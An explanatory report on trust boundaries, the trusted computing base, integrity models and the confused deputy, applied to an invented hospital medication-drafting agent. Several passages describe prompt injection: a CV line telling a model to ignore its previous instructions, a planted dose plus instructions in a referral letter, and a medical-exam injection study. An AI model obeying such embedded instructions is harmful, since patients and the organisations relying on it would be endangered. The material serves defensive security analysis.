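# Trust boundaries in threat modeling and system boundaries in safety analysis, and where a language model belongs

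## Background: security, safety and the example used throughout

Threat modeling and hazard analysis are ways to work out how a system could fail before it does. Security engineers use threat modeling to find out how someone could attack a system, while safety engineers use hazard analysis to find out how a system could hurt people or destroy something of value. The methods developed in separate professions, but a hospital or an aircraft maker now needs both, often for the same software. Both start with a diagram of the system, on which engineers draw boundaries.

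Security engineers draw trust boundaries between parts of a system that differ in privilege, security policy or the grounds for trusting them. In safety analysis, the system boundary separates the system that engineers analyse for hazards from its environment, which is everything outside the system that can affect it or be harmed by it. Both concepts are older than language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and it is not obvious where a language model belongs in relation to either boundary.

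### What each kind of engineer looks for

The *Threat Modeling Manifesto*, by Braiterman, Shostack, Marcil and colleagues, reduces threat modeling to four questions: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether it did a good enough job. A safety engineer could ask the same questions, but a threat modeler answers the second one differently. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*, a guide for software teams, recommends "thinking like an attacker", which means asking how somebody could abuse a product instead of how it should work. The team draws the system, usually as a data flow diagram (a drawing of processes, data stores, outside parties and the data moving between them), and lists what is worth protecting. It also writes down its assumptions, for instance that every logged-in user means well, and considers what happens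 if they are false. A complete description of a threat includes the attacker, the conditions the attack needs, the steps the attacker takes and the resulting damage.

Hazard analysis begins with the harm to be prevented. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes one technique, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, in which stakeholders first list the losses they refuse to accept, such as a death or a leak of sensitive data. The analyst then works backwards to the hazards, which are system states that could lead to those losses, and from those to the commands, missing commands and misunderstandings that could cause the hazards.

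One of their cases is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that had to switch off its descent engines as soon as sensors on its landing legs detected touchdown. The sensors normally also gave false signals when the legs unfolded, but the software requirements did not mention this. Although no part had broken and nobody wanted the spacecraft to crash, the software treated these signals as a landing and shut down the engines while the craft was still 40 metres up.

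Security work assumes that someone wants to cause the crash, while safety work has traditionally dealt with unintended causes such as worn parts, confusing screens and requirements that no one wrote down. A low failure rate is therefore less reassuring in security. Suppose a program mishandles one input in ten million. If inputs arrive more or less at random, an engineer can estimate how often the fault will occur and perhaps decide to accept it. An attacker who learns of the fault will send that input on purpose, whenever that serves their purpose.

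Karanikas (2018) describes a framework by Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet that sorts risks by whether they are malicious or accidental, and by whether they come from the system or its environment. *If it's not secure it's not safe*, a short article from the consultancy Adelard, also separates safety from security by direction: safety protects the environment from the system, and security protects the system from the environment. This distinction is a helpful first approximation, but safety and security overlap in practice. Leveson and Thomas themselves count leaked data as a loss and apply their technique to security as well.

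A measure that solves a problem for one profession can create one for the other. Leveson and Thomas describe a rental car company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. This made sense against thieves, but nobody had considered that cars on a ferry also move with their engines off. The device disabled the rental cars during the crossing, nobody could drive them ashore, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

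### Language models, agents and prompt injection

A language model takes in text and produces text. Software first splits the input into a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then calculates which token is likely to come next. *How coding agents work*, by the programmer Willison, gives the example of "the cat sat on the", to which a model will almost certainly add "mat". The software adds the new token to the end of the sequence and runs the model again, so the answer grows one token at a time. Apart from what it learned in training, the model can use only what is in its input, called the prompt, which can include the developer's instructions, the user's question and any documents.

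A language model on its own cannot look anything up or change anything, but an agent can. *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (Willison, 2025) defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is a function that ordinary software offers, such as searching a database or sending a message, and the developer describes the available tools in the prompt. A tool call is model output, in an agreed format, that names a tool and gives the values to use with it. The model only writes the call. A conventional program around it, called the agent program, reads the call, runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the prompt and runs the model again.

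*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. According to a summary by the technology news site InfoQ (2026), the loop ends when the model produces a message for the user and signals that it is done. OpenAI points out that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, possibly enough to fill the context window, the maximum number of tokens that input and output together may occupy.

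The loop makes boundaries awkward to draw. The model affects the outside world only through text that the agent program acts on, and tool results enter the same sequence as the developer's instructions.

Prompt injection is text in a model's input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), by David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example from recruiting. A company instructs a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. One candidate hides a line in a CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The model receives the company's instructions and the candidate's line as one sequence of tokens, and it may follow the candidate's line.

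This is an indirect injection because the candidate leaves text where the model will read it, without talking to the model. In a direct injection, the attacker types the instruction into the conversation. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), which draws this distinction, adds that in an agent, an injected instruction can change which tool the model calls and which values it supplies. David C advises designers to assume the worst case, that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call.

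An injection can also be written as an argument instead of an order. In *The Model Knows Better*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) added one passage to the end of each case in questions from medical licensing exams. Some passages instructed the model to choose a particular wrong answer, while others argued for it in the style of a clinical note. Without a defence, about 22% to 61% of the questions that a system had originally answered correctly flipped to the attacker's choice, depending on the model and on whether it worked alone or in a group of agents that discussed the case.

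In one case, a planted note that cited expert consensus changed the advice for a newborn exposed to HIV from preventive medication to reassurance. Yet when the researchers separately asked the same models whether the patient's findings supported the planted text, the models rejected it in 84 to 89% of the cases in which they had followed it. The models were mid-sized open ones and every attacked case contained an injection, so these figures can't be used to predict how often this would happen in a hospital, but they make it hard to argue that medical knowledge alone protects a model.

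### The ward assistant

The ward assistant is an invented system that a hospital ward uses to draft medication orders for newly admitted patients. Its language model runs on the servers of an outside company, the model provider. The agent program runs on the hospital's servers and offers the model three tools. One fetches the patient record, another fetches referral letters that outside clinics write, and the third submits a draft order consisting of a drug, a dose and a schedule.

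Each draft order goes to the dose checker, which is ordinary code with no language model in it. The checker looks up the drug and rejects any dose above a fixed limit. The limits come from the drug database, which a national body maintains and the hospital only downloads. If the draft passes, it appears on a nurse's screen, and the nurse approves or rejects it. The order system, also ordinary code, sends approved orders to the pharmacy.

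Real products come close to this. Epic, which makes software for patient records, reported in August 2026 that clinicians at Ochsner Health in Louisiana had started using a new version of its assistant. It summarised one patient's record before a visit, and for another patient it drafted orders for the ointments and medications that the clinician had just discussed. This is the vendor's account of a pilot with four clinicians. Epic uses various models through Microsoft's cloud platform, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's AI scribe goes live as EHR giant touts strong adoption*. MedTech Dive reports that clinicians have to review suggested orders before placing them.

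A hospital can also run the model entirely inside its own network. Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, describes such an assistant at a Belgian university hospital, where 1,028 people used it over five months, mainly to find and summarise information and to draft notes. The ward assistant in this report has an outside provider because that makes the boundaries harder to draw.

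Epic's tool drafts orders from what the clinician and the patient say in the room, whereas the ward assistant also relies on letters from people the ward has never met. This difference matters for security because, as Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, an attacker could put instructions into imported notes or outside documents that a hospital's model later reads. For an assistant that prepares medication changes at discharge, they recommend that a clinician approve each change before it reaches the medication list. The nurse has the same job on the invented ward.

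Suppose a patient with an irregular heartbeat takes the blood thinner apixaban, 5 milligrams twice a day. A referral letter gives the dose as 10 milligrams twice a day. Doctors prescribe that much for the first week of treating a blood clot, so it is within the dose checker's limit. The model copies it into a draft order, and the dose checker lets it through. The nurse, with a dozen other drafts to read, approves it. The order system sends it to the pharmacy, and the patient is at risk of a serious bleed.

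The wrong figure could have got into the letter by accident or through an attack, and the patient is in the same danger either way. A clerk at the clinic may have copied it from an old note, written when the patient did have a clot. Or an intruder in the clinic's computers may have put it there, along with an instruction for the model to prefer the letter wherever it differs from the patient record. A traditional hazard analyst would consider the clerk's mistake, while a threat modeler would consider the intruder.

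Unlike the clerk's slip, the intruder's extra sentence gives the model a command. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) distinguishes the authority to decide what a document contains from the authority to direct the agent that reads it. The clinic is entitled to report the dose it believes the patient takes, but neither the clinic nor anyone who breaks into its computers is entitled to tell the ward's language model how to do its work. The model, however, receives the report and the command as one text, and from that text it writes a draft order under the hospital's name.

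Both analysts therefore have to decide where the model belongs relative to their boundaries. It runs on another company's machines, and the hospital's designers can change its prompt and tools but not the model itself, which is a reason to draw it outside. But the ward depends on it to read the letters correctly, much as it depends on the dose checker to compare two numbers, which is a reason to draw it inside. An engineer might treat it as a trusted component, as an untrusted processor of input whose every output needs checking, or as an actor with its own authority, like a junior member of staff.

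## Trust boundaries in data flow diagrams

Threat modelers adopted the data flow diagram from software design, where it dates from the 1970s. In such a diagram, a process is a running program or computation, and a data store is a place that holds data, such as a file or database. An outside party is a person or system that exchanges data with the system under study but is not part of it. Microsoft's *Data-flow diagram elements* defines it as something "outside of your direct control". A data flow is the movement of data between any of these. Engineers usually draw processes as circles, data stores as pairs of parallel lines, outside parties as rectangles and flows as arrows, although O'Reilly's *Chapter 1. Modeling Systems* notes that these shapes are a convention, not an official standard.

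For security work, engineers mark trust boundaries by drawing dotted or dashed lines across the arrows. A boundary can run between the public internet and a private network, between two virtual machines, or between ordinary programs and the core of the operating system. Microsoft advises teams to look closely at whatever crosses the line, because the receiving side often has to check who is calling and what they are allowed to do, and may have to treat the data as untrusted until it has been checked.

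### What the line stands for

Engineers agree more on how to draw a trust boundary than on what it means. *Threat Modeling*, a 2006 article by Hernan, Lambert and two other Microsoft security specialists, defines it as the border between trusted and untrusted elements. The article also calls it "perhaps the most subjective" element of the diagram, because trust depends on the task. For example, you may trust your dentist with your teeth but probably not with your car's spark plugs.

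A change of privilege is easier to identify. OWASP's *CRV2 AppThreatModeling*, an archived guide from a software security non-profit, uses the term "privilege boundary" for the place where privilege levels change as data moves through an application. On the ward, privilege changes between the agent program, which can only submit drafts, and the order system, which can send orders to the pharmacy.

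Other engineers define trust boundaries by the principals involved. *What makes trust boundaries a challenging concept?*, a discussion among practitioners on Threat Modeling Connect, includes the answer "A boundary is where principals can interact." Shostack + Friends Blog quotes the security engineer Crispin Cowan's definition of a principal as any active entity whose access privileges differ in some way from those of a component it talks to. In Leviathan Security's *The Calculus of Threat Modeling*, Cowan defines an attack surface against a principal as a place where another principal can interact with it, and the principal's trust boundary as the total set of those attack surfaces.

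*Trust Boundary Semantic Gaps* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2026) defines a trust boundary as a place where the security policy changes and something crosses from one side to the other. MITRE, which maintains a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes a trust boundary as a line through a single program, with untrusted data on one side and data assumed to be trustworthy on the other.

Suppose the ward assistant's agent program fetches a referral letter and holds the text in memory next to the patient record. These definitions differ on whether there is a trust boundary between the letter and the record.

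| A trust boundary is | Source | Between the letter and the record? |
|---|---|---|
| A border between trusted and untrusted elements | Hernan and colleagues | No, because the program is one element |
| A change of privilege | OWASP | No, because the program's permissions stay the same |
| A place where principals interact | Threat Modeling Connect | No, because the program is one principal |
| A change of security policy | Kim and colleagues | Only if the designers divide the program into parts with different policies |
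| A line between untrusted and trusted data | MITRE | Yes, until some code has validated the letter |

The answer matters because the intruder's command to the model arrives in the letter. An engineer who looks only for changes of privilege would have no reason to examine this point in the program. MITRE lists mixing trusted and untrusted data in one data structure as a separate weakness.

Sources also disagree about how to represent one-sided trust. The hospital relies on the national body for its dose limits, but the national body does not rely on the hospital for anything. O'Reilly says the boundary symbol should enclose elements that trust one another equally, and recommends a note on the data flow here instead. Kim and colleagues treat each direction as a separate boundary, with its own checks and requirements.

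In practice, the trust boundaries in one diagram can mean different things. *Security Threat Modeling* (Sion, Yskout and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a hospital information system that sends health data to a cloud service. The lines around the hospital and the cloud service show where the software runs, while a line around the cloud storage marks a different level of privilege. The line around the cloud service may also mean that the attacker is assumed to be outside it, but that assumption may not hold for the hospital.

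In *Threat Model Thursday*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Adam Shostack, who co-wrote the 2006 article, proposes that a boundary also indicates that some control separates principals. The number of boundaries can still depend on the point of view. In his example, two clients that distrust each other connect to the same server. A diagram drawn from either client's point of view needs a boundary between the clients, but one drawn from the server's point of view may not.

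*Boundaries, Not Trust Boundaries (Threat Model Thursday)*, a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, reports that some of Shostack's students got stuck on the meaning of "trust", so the new edition of his textbook just uses "boundary". Another post on the blog, *Why do we call them trust boundaries?*, reports that *Writing Secure Code*, by Howard and LeBlanc, mentions trust boundaries in its 2003 edition but not in its 2002 edition.

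Most of these uses fit the broad definition of a trust boundary as a place where privilege, security policy or the grounds for trust change. But the line is useful to the next reader only if the person who draws it also writes down which of the three changes there.

### STRIDE and the Fabrikam database

STRIDE, an acronym of six kinds of threat, is Microsoft's method for turning a diagram into a list of threats. The team divides the system into elements, asks which threats apply to each one, chooses countermeasures, and repeats this until it can accept the remaining threats. Shostack (2007) explains in *stride chart* that Microsoft used to ask developers to brainstorm threats and found that this worked much better with some structure. The table gives his definition of each threat and the elements to which Hernan and colleagues apply it.

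| Threat | What the attacker does | What it violates | Process | Data flow | Data store | Outside party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Impersonates someone or something | Authentication | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| Tampering | Modifies data or code | Integrity | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Repudiation | Denies having done something | Non-repudiation | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| Information disclosure | Exposes information to someone not authorised to see it | Confidentiality | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
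| Denial of service | Makes a service slow or unavailable | Availability | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Elevation of privilege | Gains abilities without authorisation | Authorisation | Yes | – | – | – |

Hernan and colleagues demonstrate the method on an invented company, Fabrikam, which wants to collect accounting files from its salespeople's computers, analyse them on a central server and produce weekly reports. In their first diagram, each client has a salesperson, an accounting application, its data and a program that sends the files. The server has a collection process, an analysis process, a list of sales systems and an analysis database. A single trust boundary separates the clients from the server.

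Before looking for threats, Hernan and colleagues notice that this diagram shows data going into the analysis database but nobody reading it. Whoever reads the data matters for security because it includes confidential sales figures, even though the customer never mentioned a reader and a designer might call that part out of scope. Hernan and colleagues therefore recommend that every data store have a user who reads or writes it, and that a process always carry the data between the user and the store.

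The revised diagram merges the two server processes and replaces everything on the client side with outside parties. It leaves out the accounting application and the sending program, although Fabrikam presumably supplies both. Anyone who controls a salesperson's laptop can write a different program and send the server whatever they like, so the server's designers can't rely on how the official software behaves. A complete analysis would include a second model for the clients, with the server as the outside party.

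The team then goes through the flows. Someone could alter or read a sales file on its way across the internet, or block access to the server on the last day of a quarter, when every salesperson needs it. Someone could also add a false entry to the list of sales systems, and the server would then accept invented sales.

The flow from the analysis process to its database is harder to judge because it stays inside the trust boundary. Hernan and colleagues imagine a strict theorist, who sees no need to worry about things inside the boundary because the team trusts them, and a strict practitioner, who replies that anything can fail. They sympathise with both, and give the flow across the internet more attention but the internal one still some. Their best reason for examining the internal flow is that the boundary may be in the wrong place. The diagram seems to imply that the process and the database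 share a machine, but if the database is on a remote one, the flow between them is about as exposed as the flow from the clients.

STRIDE's own developers acknowledge that a team can protect every element and still not know that the whole system is secure, because threats often appear only when systems are joined together. *Introducing Systems Thinking as a Framework for Teaching and Assessing Threat Modeling* (Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) examines whether this weakness appears in the work of software engineering students at Purdue University. Students who had learned only STRIDE concentrated on threats to single components and tended to discount threats to the whole system. A later class that also had a lecture on how parts of a system interact addressed both kinds. But that class was also given a commercial modeling tool and asked for more detailed reasons, so the lecture may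 not explain all of the improvement.

### When a check works and the attack succeeds anyway

Hernan and colleagues mention one attack on Fabrikam that works even though no component is broken. Two salespeople, Vishal and Eric, are competing for a trip to Hawaii, and Eric submits the same sales file twice. The file really comes from Eric and nobody has altered it, so a server that checks only the sender and the file's integrity will count the sales twice.

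Kim and colleagues describe such cases formally. They divide a system into domains, which are sets of components that share a security policy and security assumptions. An artifact is anything that passes from one domain to another, such as a message, a login token or a software update. A trust boundary exists from domain D₁ to a different domain D₂ if the design allows at least one artifact to pass from D₁ to D₂.

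When an artifact A arrives, D₂ checks its form. This includes data formats and also signatures and login tokens, which Kim and colleagues count as form because a valid signature does not establish that the contents are safe. If A passes, the check has established a set of statements about it, written Φ(A). For D₂ to process A safely, certain requirements must hold, written R₂(A). A trust boundary semantic gap exists when

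Φ(A) ⊭ R₂(A),

which means that the established statements do not entail the requirements. Everything the check established can be true while A is still unsafe. In Eric's case, Φ(A) includes that the file is his and unaltered, but R₂(A) also includes that the server has not counted it before.

The definition applies only when a check exists, works correctly and enforces what the designers intended it to enforce. A missing check or a programming error is a different problem. Kim and colleagues therefore considered 81 publicly documented attacks from 2014 to 2025 and excluded six in which the check at the exploited boundary was absent or broken. For the other 75 they recorded what crossed each boundary, what the check established and what the receiving domain still lacked. They sorted the gaps into four dimensions, and most attacks involved several:

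- **Identity**, in 64 incidents (85.3%): the credentials are valid, but the wrong person is using them.
- **Spatial**, in 62 (82.7%): an address or path is well formed but leads somewhere the receiver did not intend.
- **Interpretation**, in 59 (78.7%): the input has the right form but causes behaviour that the receiver did not expect.
- **Temporal**, in 40 (53.3%): a statement was true at the time of the check but no longer holds when the receiver relies on it.

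Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging program, combined two of them. An attacker sent text for the program to record. The text was a valid log message but also contained a lookup instruction, which the program carried out (interpretation). The lookup made the program contact a server the attacker controlled (spatial).

These percentages describe only the chosen incidents, so we can't use them to estimate how common such gaps are among attacks in general. The selection rule is also not entirely clear. Kim and colleagues list memory-safety errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not, as one reason for excluding an incident, yet they mention memory corruption among the incidents they kept. They acknowledge that some gaps may be easier to observe than others in public reports.

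Their main case is the attack on SolarWinds, whose Orion software monitors networks for companies and government agencies. Intruders got into the computers SolarWinds uses to build Orion and put a backdoor, a hidden means of access, into updates from March to June 2020. About 18,000 organisations installed these updates.

The attack passed the checks at four boundaries. The intruders entered the build server with valid credentials. Their software replaced source files just before compilation, the step that turns source code into a runnable program. The altered code therefore compiled without errors and received a genuine SolarWinds signature before it moved to the distribution server. Customers' systems verified the signature and installed the update. The backdoor then contacted the attackers in traffic that followed the normal protocols and resembled Orion's own.

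The customers' check could confirm only that SolarWinds had signed the program. A stricter signature check would have made no difference, because SolarWinds had signed the altered version. Kim and colleagues would put the remedy at the build server's output, where the gap first appears. If someone independently rebuilds the program from the same source code, the result will differ from the altered version. A STRIDE analysis would correctly identify tampering and might recommend code signing, which SolarWinds already had. Kim and colleagues also ask what the receiver still doesn't know once the recommended control has worked.

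The trust boundaries in the SolarWinds case were reconstructed from public reports after the attack, because SolarWinds has not published the design of its build system. The case therefore shows that the method can explain a known attack, but not that a team using it in 2019 would have found the problem.

### Do the diagrams contain enough information?

Sion and colleagues argue that data flow diagrams leave out too much of what a threat modeler needs to know. Besides the ambiguous boundary, they object that an arrow has a label but no description of the data, so the diagram does not distinguish data that a program only stores from data that it executes. This distinction matters in SQL injection, where an attacker gets a program to run database commands hidden in ordinary input. The diagram also has no place to record that an application depends on a lower layer for its security, such as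 the encryption of its network connection, and no clear way to show which process runs on which machine. In the worst case, only the people who attended the meeting know this information.

One response is to record more in the diagram. *The analysis approach of ThreatGet* (Christl and Tarrach, 2021) describes a tool from the Austrian Institute of Technology whose diagrams assign types to elements, connections and boundaries, and show assets such as passwords as separate objects with properties. In the paper's example, a phone sends unencrypted login details over a wireless connection. Because the diagram records the missing encryption, software can search it for known dangerous patterns.

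The extra detail takes work, and Sion and colleagues concede that people use these diagrams because they are simple. Anyone can learn the symbols in minutes and help draw the system. Shostack objects to the word "enough" in their title, since different organisations need different things from a diagram. He and Sion later worked on a compromise with Faily, Scandariato and a fifth author. *Contextualisation of Data Flow Diagrams for security analysis* (2020) keeps the diagram simple and combines it with other models of the system to find tainted data flows.

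Sion and colleagues give an argument and an example, but they don't measure how many threats teams miss. More detailed symbols also can't fix a diagram that no longer matches the software. Abi-Antoun, Wang and Torr had already warned in *Checking Threat Modeling Data Flow Diagrams for Implementation Conformance and Security* (2006) that a diagram may omit some of the points where data enters the real program. For a first analysis, a simple diagram with written notes seems better, provided the notes cover what changes at each boundary and what each check establishes.

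### The ward assistant's boundaries

In the ward assistant's diagram, the agent program, the dose checker and the order system are clearly processes. The data stores are the patient record, the referral letters and the hospital's copy of the drug database. The outside clinics, the national body, the pharmacy and the nurse are outside parties. The nurse is included among them, despite working for the hospital, because these diagrams treat people as end points and no designer can program them. Every data store must have a reader or writer, so the diagram also includes the ward staff who write the patient record, whom a description of the assistant could easily omit.

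Suppose the hospital verifies the sender of every letter and the signature on every database update. Four boundaries then look like this:

| Boundary, and what changes there | What crosses | What the check establishes | What the receiver still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic to hospital: grounds for trust | Referral letter | The letter came from the clinic's account | The dose is correct, and the text contains no commands for the model |
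| National body to hospital: grounds for trust | Drug database update | The national body signed the update | The dose limits are correct |
| Agent program to dose checker: security policy | Draft order | The drug is in the database and the dose is within the limit | The dose is right for this patient |
| Nurse to order system: privilege | Approval | Someone logged in as a nurse approved the draft | The nurse compared the draft with the patient's condition |

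The apixaban order from the earlier example passes three of these checks, all of which work as designed. The gap starts in the letter and carries over into the draft order, much as the altered program was passed on to SolarWinds' customers. Lowering the dose checker's limit would be a poor remedy, because 10 milligrams twice a day is the right dose for some patients. It would make more sense to confirm the dose with the patient or the clinic before anyone relies on the letter.

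Another boundary runs between the hospital's servers and the model provider's. It is easy to justify because patient data leaves the hospital there and another company's security policy applies beyond it. But this boundary only shows where the machines are, and the team still has to choose a symbol for the model.

If the team draws the model as a process, all six STRIDE threats apply, including elevation of privilege, the closest match for a letter that lets its author use the model's tools. If the team draws the model as an outside party, only spoofing and repudiation apply, and the team may never ask how a letter could take control of the model. But the team would then have to treat the model as Fabrikam's server treats the laptops, and design the agent program to handle any tool call the model might send.

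## What it means to call a component trusted

The ward's dose checker is a trusted component, and the laptops that send sales files to Fabrikam's server are not. A security engineer who calls the dose checker trusted means only that the ward depends on it. If it fails, an overdose can reach the nurse's screen. A faulty or hostile laptop does much less harm, because Fabrikam's designers assume that a laptop may send anything.

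### Trusted and trustworthy

Ross Anderson's *Security Engineering* uses a definition from the US National Security Agency (NSA). A trusted component is one whose failure can break the security policy, which is a short statement of how a system protects what matters. A trustworthy component is one that won't fail. Anderson's example is an NSA employee who sells secret keys to a Chinese diplomat. The employee is trusted, because the agency's secrets depend on them, but is not trustworthy.

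A component can also be trustworthy without being trusted. Suppose an engineer proves there are no errors in the program that prints the hospital's logo on its letters. No rule about medication depends on the logo, so the program isn't trusted for medication orders.

Gollmann (2006), in *Why Trust is Bad for Security*, recalls that in the 1980s engineers called a component trustworthy if it came with evidence that it would not violate the policy. This definition is easier to apply than the NSA's, because nobody can observe that a component will never fail. Under it, a program can work perfectly for twenty years and still not count as trustworthy if that record is the only evidence.

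Gollmann writes that trusted components "are those that can hurt you", but other people take the word to mean the opposite. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body, defines its "roots of trust" as components that must behave as expected because nobody could detect their misbehavior. That is the old meaning, but the definition then moves on to the trustworthiness of the whole platform, as if the second followed from the first. Gollmann also notes that limiting someone's access need not express distrust. The ward's agent program can only submit drafts because it has no need to do more, and the limit doesn't indicate how well its programmers wrote it.

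### The trusted computing base

The Orange Book, a US Department of Defense standard (1985), defines the trusted computing base as all the protection mechanisms in a computer system, including hardware, that together enforce its security policy. Designers have to build this base so that protection does not depend on anything outside it.

The policy therefore determines what belongs in the base. Suppose the hospital's policy is that no order reaches the pharmacy unless the dose is within the limit and a nurse has approved it. The base then contains the dose checker, the order system, the nurses' login and approval screen, the hospital's copy of the drug database, and the computers and operating systems they run on. The language model is outside the base because, whatever it writes, an order above the limit or without approval won't reach the pharmacy.

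The mistaken apixaban order complies with this policy. If the hospital instead promises that every order has the right dose for the patient, keeping that promise depends on someone or something reading the referral letter correctly. The model may then have to join the trusted computing base. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) warn in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that this makes the base probabilistic.

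Engineers want the base to be small, and Saltzer and Schroeder give the best reason in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). A mistake that opens an unwanted path to data does not show up in normal use, because people doing their jobs don't try improper paths. Someone has to find it by inspecting the program line by line, which works only if the program is small and simple. Nurses would complain on the first morning if the dose checker wrongly rejected half of all drafts, but it might accept an overdose of one rarely used drug for years before anyone noticed.

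Another reason is the extra work that trusted components require. NIST, the US standards agency, explains in guidance reproduced by myctrl.tools that they need more rigorous development and more security analysis, so a system should have no unnecessary ones. Even specialists confuse "trusted" with "trustworthy", as NIST does when it then recommends "as few trustworthy components as possible" but means trusted ones.

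### The reference monitor

James Anderson's 1972 report to the US Air Force, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, was about how people with different security clearances could share one computer. Until then the main defence had been to keep outsiders away from the machine, which did not protect against a malicious user who was authorised to use it and could write programs for it.

The report proposed a reference monitor. Whenever a subject, such as a user or a program, tries to use an object, such as a file or a device, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what each subject may do. The list is like a table with a row for each subject and a column for each object. If the entry for a payroll program and a salary file is "read", the monitor refuses the program's attempts to write to the file.

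Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking. It must be tamper-proof, because an attacker who can alter the check can disable it. The system must always invoke it. If designers let some programs skip the check, those programs become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same standards. Finally, the mechanism must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise they can't know that it works in every case.

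The GCOS III operating system, running on a Honeywell computer, failed all three requirements for a reference monitor. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write data outside that area, a program had to call the supervisor, the privileged core of the operating system, and the hardware suspended its check while most of the supervisor ran. The supervisor didn't qualify as a reference monitor either. With its supporting software, it came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many for a complete analysis, and several teams had shown that it wasn't tamper-proof by breaking in.

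Break-in tests can show that a system is insecure, but a team that fails to break in may have missed flaws. This concern was somewhat theoretical in 1972, when Anderson knew of no team that had failed.

Saltzer and Schroeder call the requirement to check every access "complete mediation", and they extend it to start-up, recovery and maintenance. They are also suspicious of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. If the order system remembers for a week that someone is a nurse, a nurse dismissed on Monday can still approve orders on Friday.

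The Department of Defense was more lenient about size. It also wanted to evaluate commercial systems, many of which were too large or complex to analyze completely, so it allowed a trusted computing base to be anything up to the entire system. Systems that couldn't be completely analyzed could earn only the lower grades. The trusted computing base is thus whatever a system actually depends on for its security, even if it falls short of the reference monitor that engineers would like it to be.

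Agent designers still use the 1972 requirements. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) runs an agent in an isolated virtual machine and places a monitor at the machine's edge, where every file and network operation has to pass. The trusted computing base consists of the isolation layer, the monitor and the host computer, and excludes the agent and its model.

### Secrecy and integrity

In Hempel and colleagues' system, the monitor asks a "decision oracle", which can be a language model or a person, when the written policy does not settle whether to allow an operation. They trust the oracle "to be benign, but not to be correct". They assume that it is not working for the attacker, but they expect it to make mistakes and let it decide only the cases that the policy leaves open.

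Trust is always relative to a property, such as secrecy or accuracy. NIST's glossary likewise ties trustworthiness to the critical requirements that a particular component has to meet. A records archive may keep referral letters secret even though nobody can vouch for the figures in them. The dose limits in the national drug database aren't secret, but they have to be right.

Military computer security was first concerned with secrecy. In the Bell–LaPadula model, which the Orange Book describes, every subject and object has a security level. A subject may read only objects at or below its own level, and may write only to objects at or above it, so a program that handles secret files can't copy them into a public one. But these two rules alone would let a clerk with no clearance write nonsense into a top-secret file.

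Kenneth Biba of MITRE turned the rules around in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). In Biba's model, a high level means that people rely heavily on the data or program being correct. Write i(s) for the integrity level of a subject s, and i(o) for that of an object o. Under the strict integrity policy,

- s may read o only if i(s) ≤ i(o);
- s may write to o only if i(o) ≤ i(s);
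- s may call on another subject t only if i(t) ≤ i(s).

A program can't read data less reliable than itself, alter data more reliable than itself, or get a more reliable program to alter that data for it.

The reading rule is often too severe, because useful programs have to read unreliable data. Biba's low-water-mark policy lets a subject read anything, but after each read its level drops to that of the data if the data's level is lower:

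new i(s) = min(i(s), i(o)).

The writing rule stays the same and applies to the new level.

For example, an ordinary program that manages stock in the hospital pharmacy starts at level 3. The dose limits are also at level 3, the stock list is at level 2, and a price list emailed by a supplier is at level 1.

| Step | Strict integrity | Low-water mark | Program's level afterwards under low-water mark |
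|---|---|---|---|
| Read the dose limits (3) | Allowed | Allowed | min(3, 3) = 3 |
| Read the stock list (2) | Refused | Allowed | min(3, 2) = 2 |
| Write to the stock list (2) | Allowed | Allowed | 2 |
| Read the price list (1) | Refused | Allowed | min(2, 1) = 1 |
| Write to the stock list (2) | Allowed | Refused | 1 |

Under strict integrity, the program may write to the stock list but never read it, which makes it useless for managing stock. Under the low-water mark, it can do its work until it opens the supplier's email. Opening the email lowers its integrity level for the rest of the run, so it can no longer change the stock list, because anything it writes might reflect what the supplier wrote. The designers could avoid the problem by giving the price list to a separate program.

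An integrity level records how far people rely on data, not whether the data is true. If the national body mistypes a dose limit, the wrong number still has level 3. Eventually, someone has to check a price in the email and enter it as reliable. The program that does this reads data at level 1 and writes at level 2, which both policies forbid, so the designers have to exempt it from the rules and rely on it to work correctly. In the Bell–LaPadula model, subjects with a similar exemption from the writing rule are called "trusted subjects". The nurse's approval has a similar role for the ward assistant's draft orders, since it turns text of doubtful origin into something the pharmacy acts on.

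### The confused deputy

A program can also cause harm while doing only what it has permission to do. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a "nearly true" case from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler on their own source code and name a file for its debugging information.

The company wanted to know which features of the programming language people used, so it changed the compiler to record this in a statistics file. The file was in SYSX, the system directory where the compiler was stored. To let the compiler write there, the company gave it a "home files license", which allowed a program to write to any file in its own directory.

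SYSX also contained the company's billing file. A customer learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging information. The operating system let the compiler open the file for writing because of the compiler's licence, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

Checking identity more carefully would not have helped, because nobody had impersonated anyone. UT Austin's lecture *The Confused Deputy* explains that the access check tests whether the compiler can write to the billing file, which it can. The customer had no such right, but the operating system didn't check the customer's permissions.

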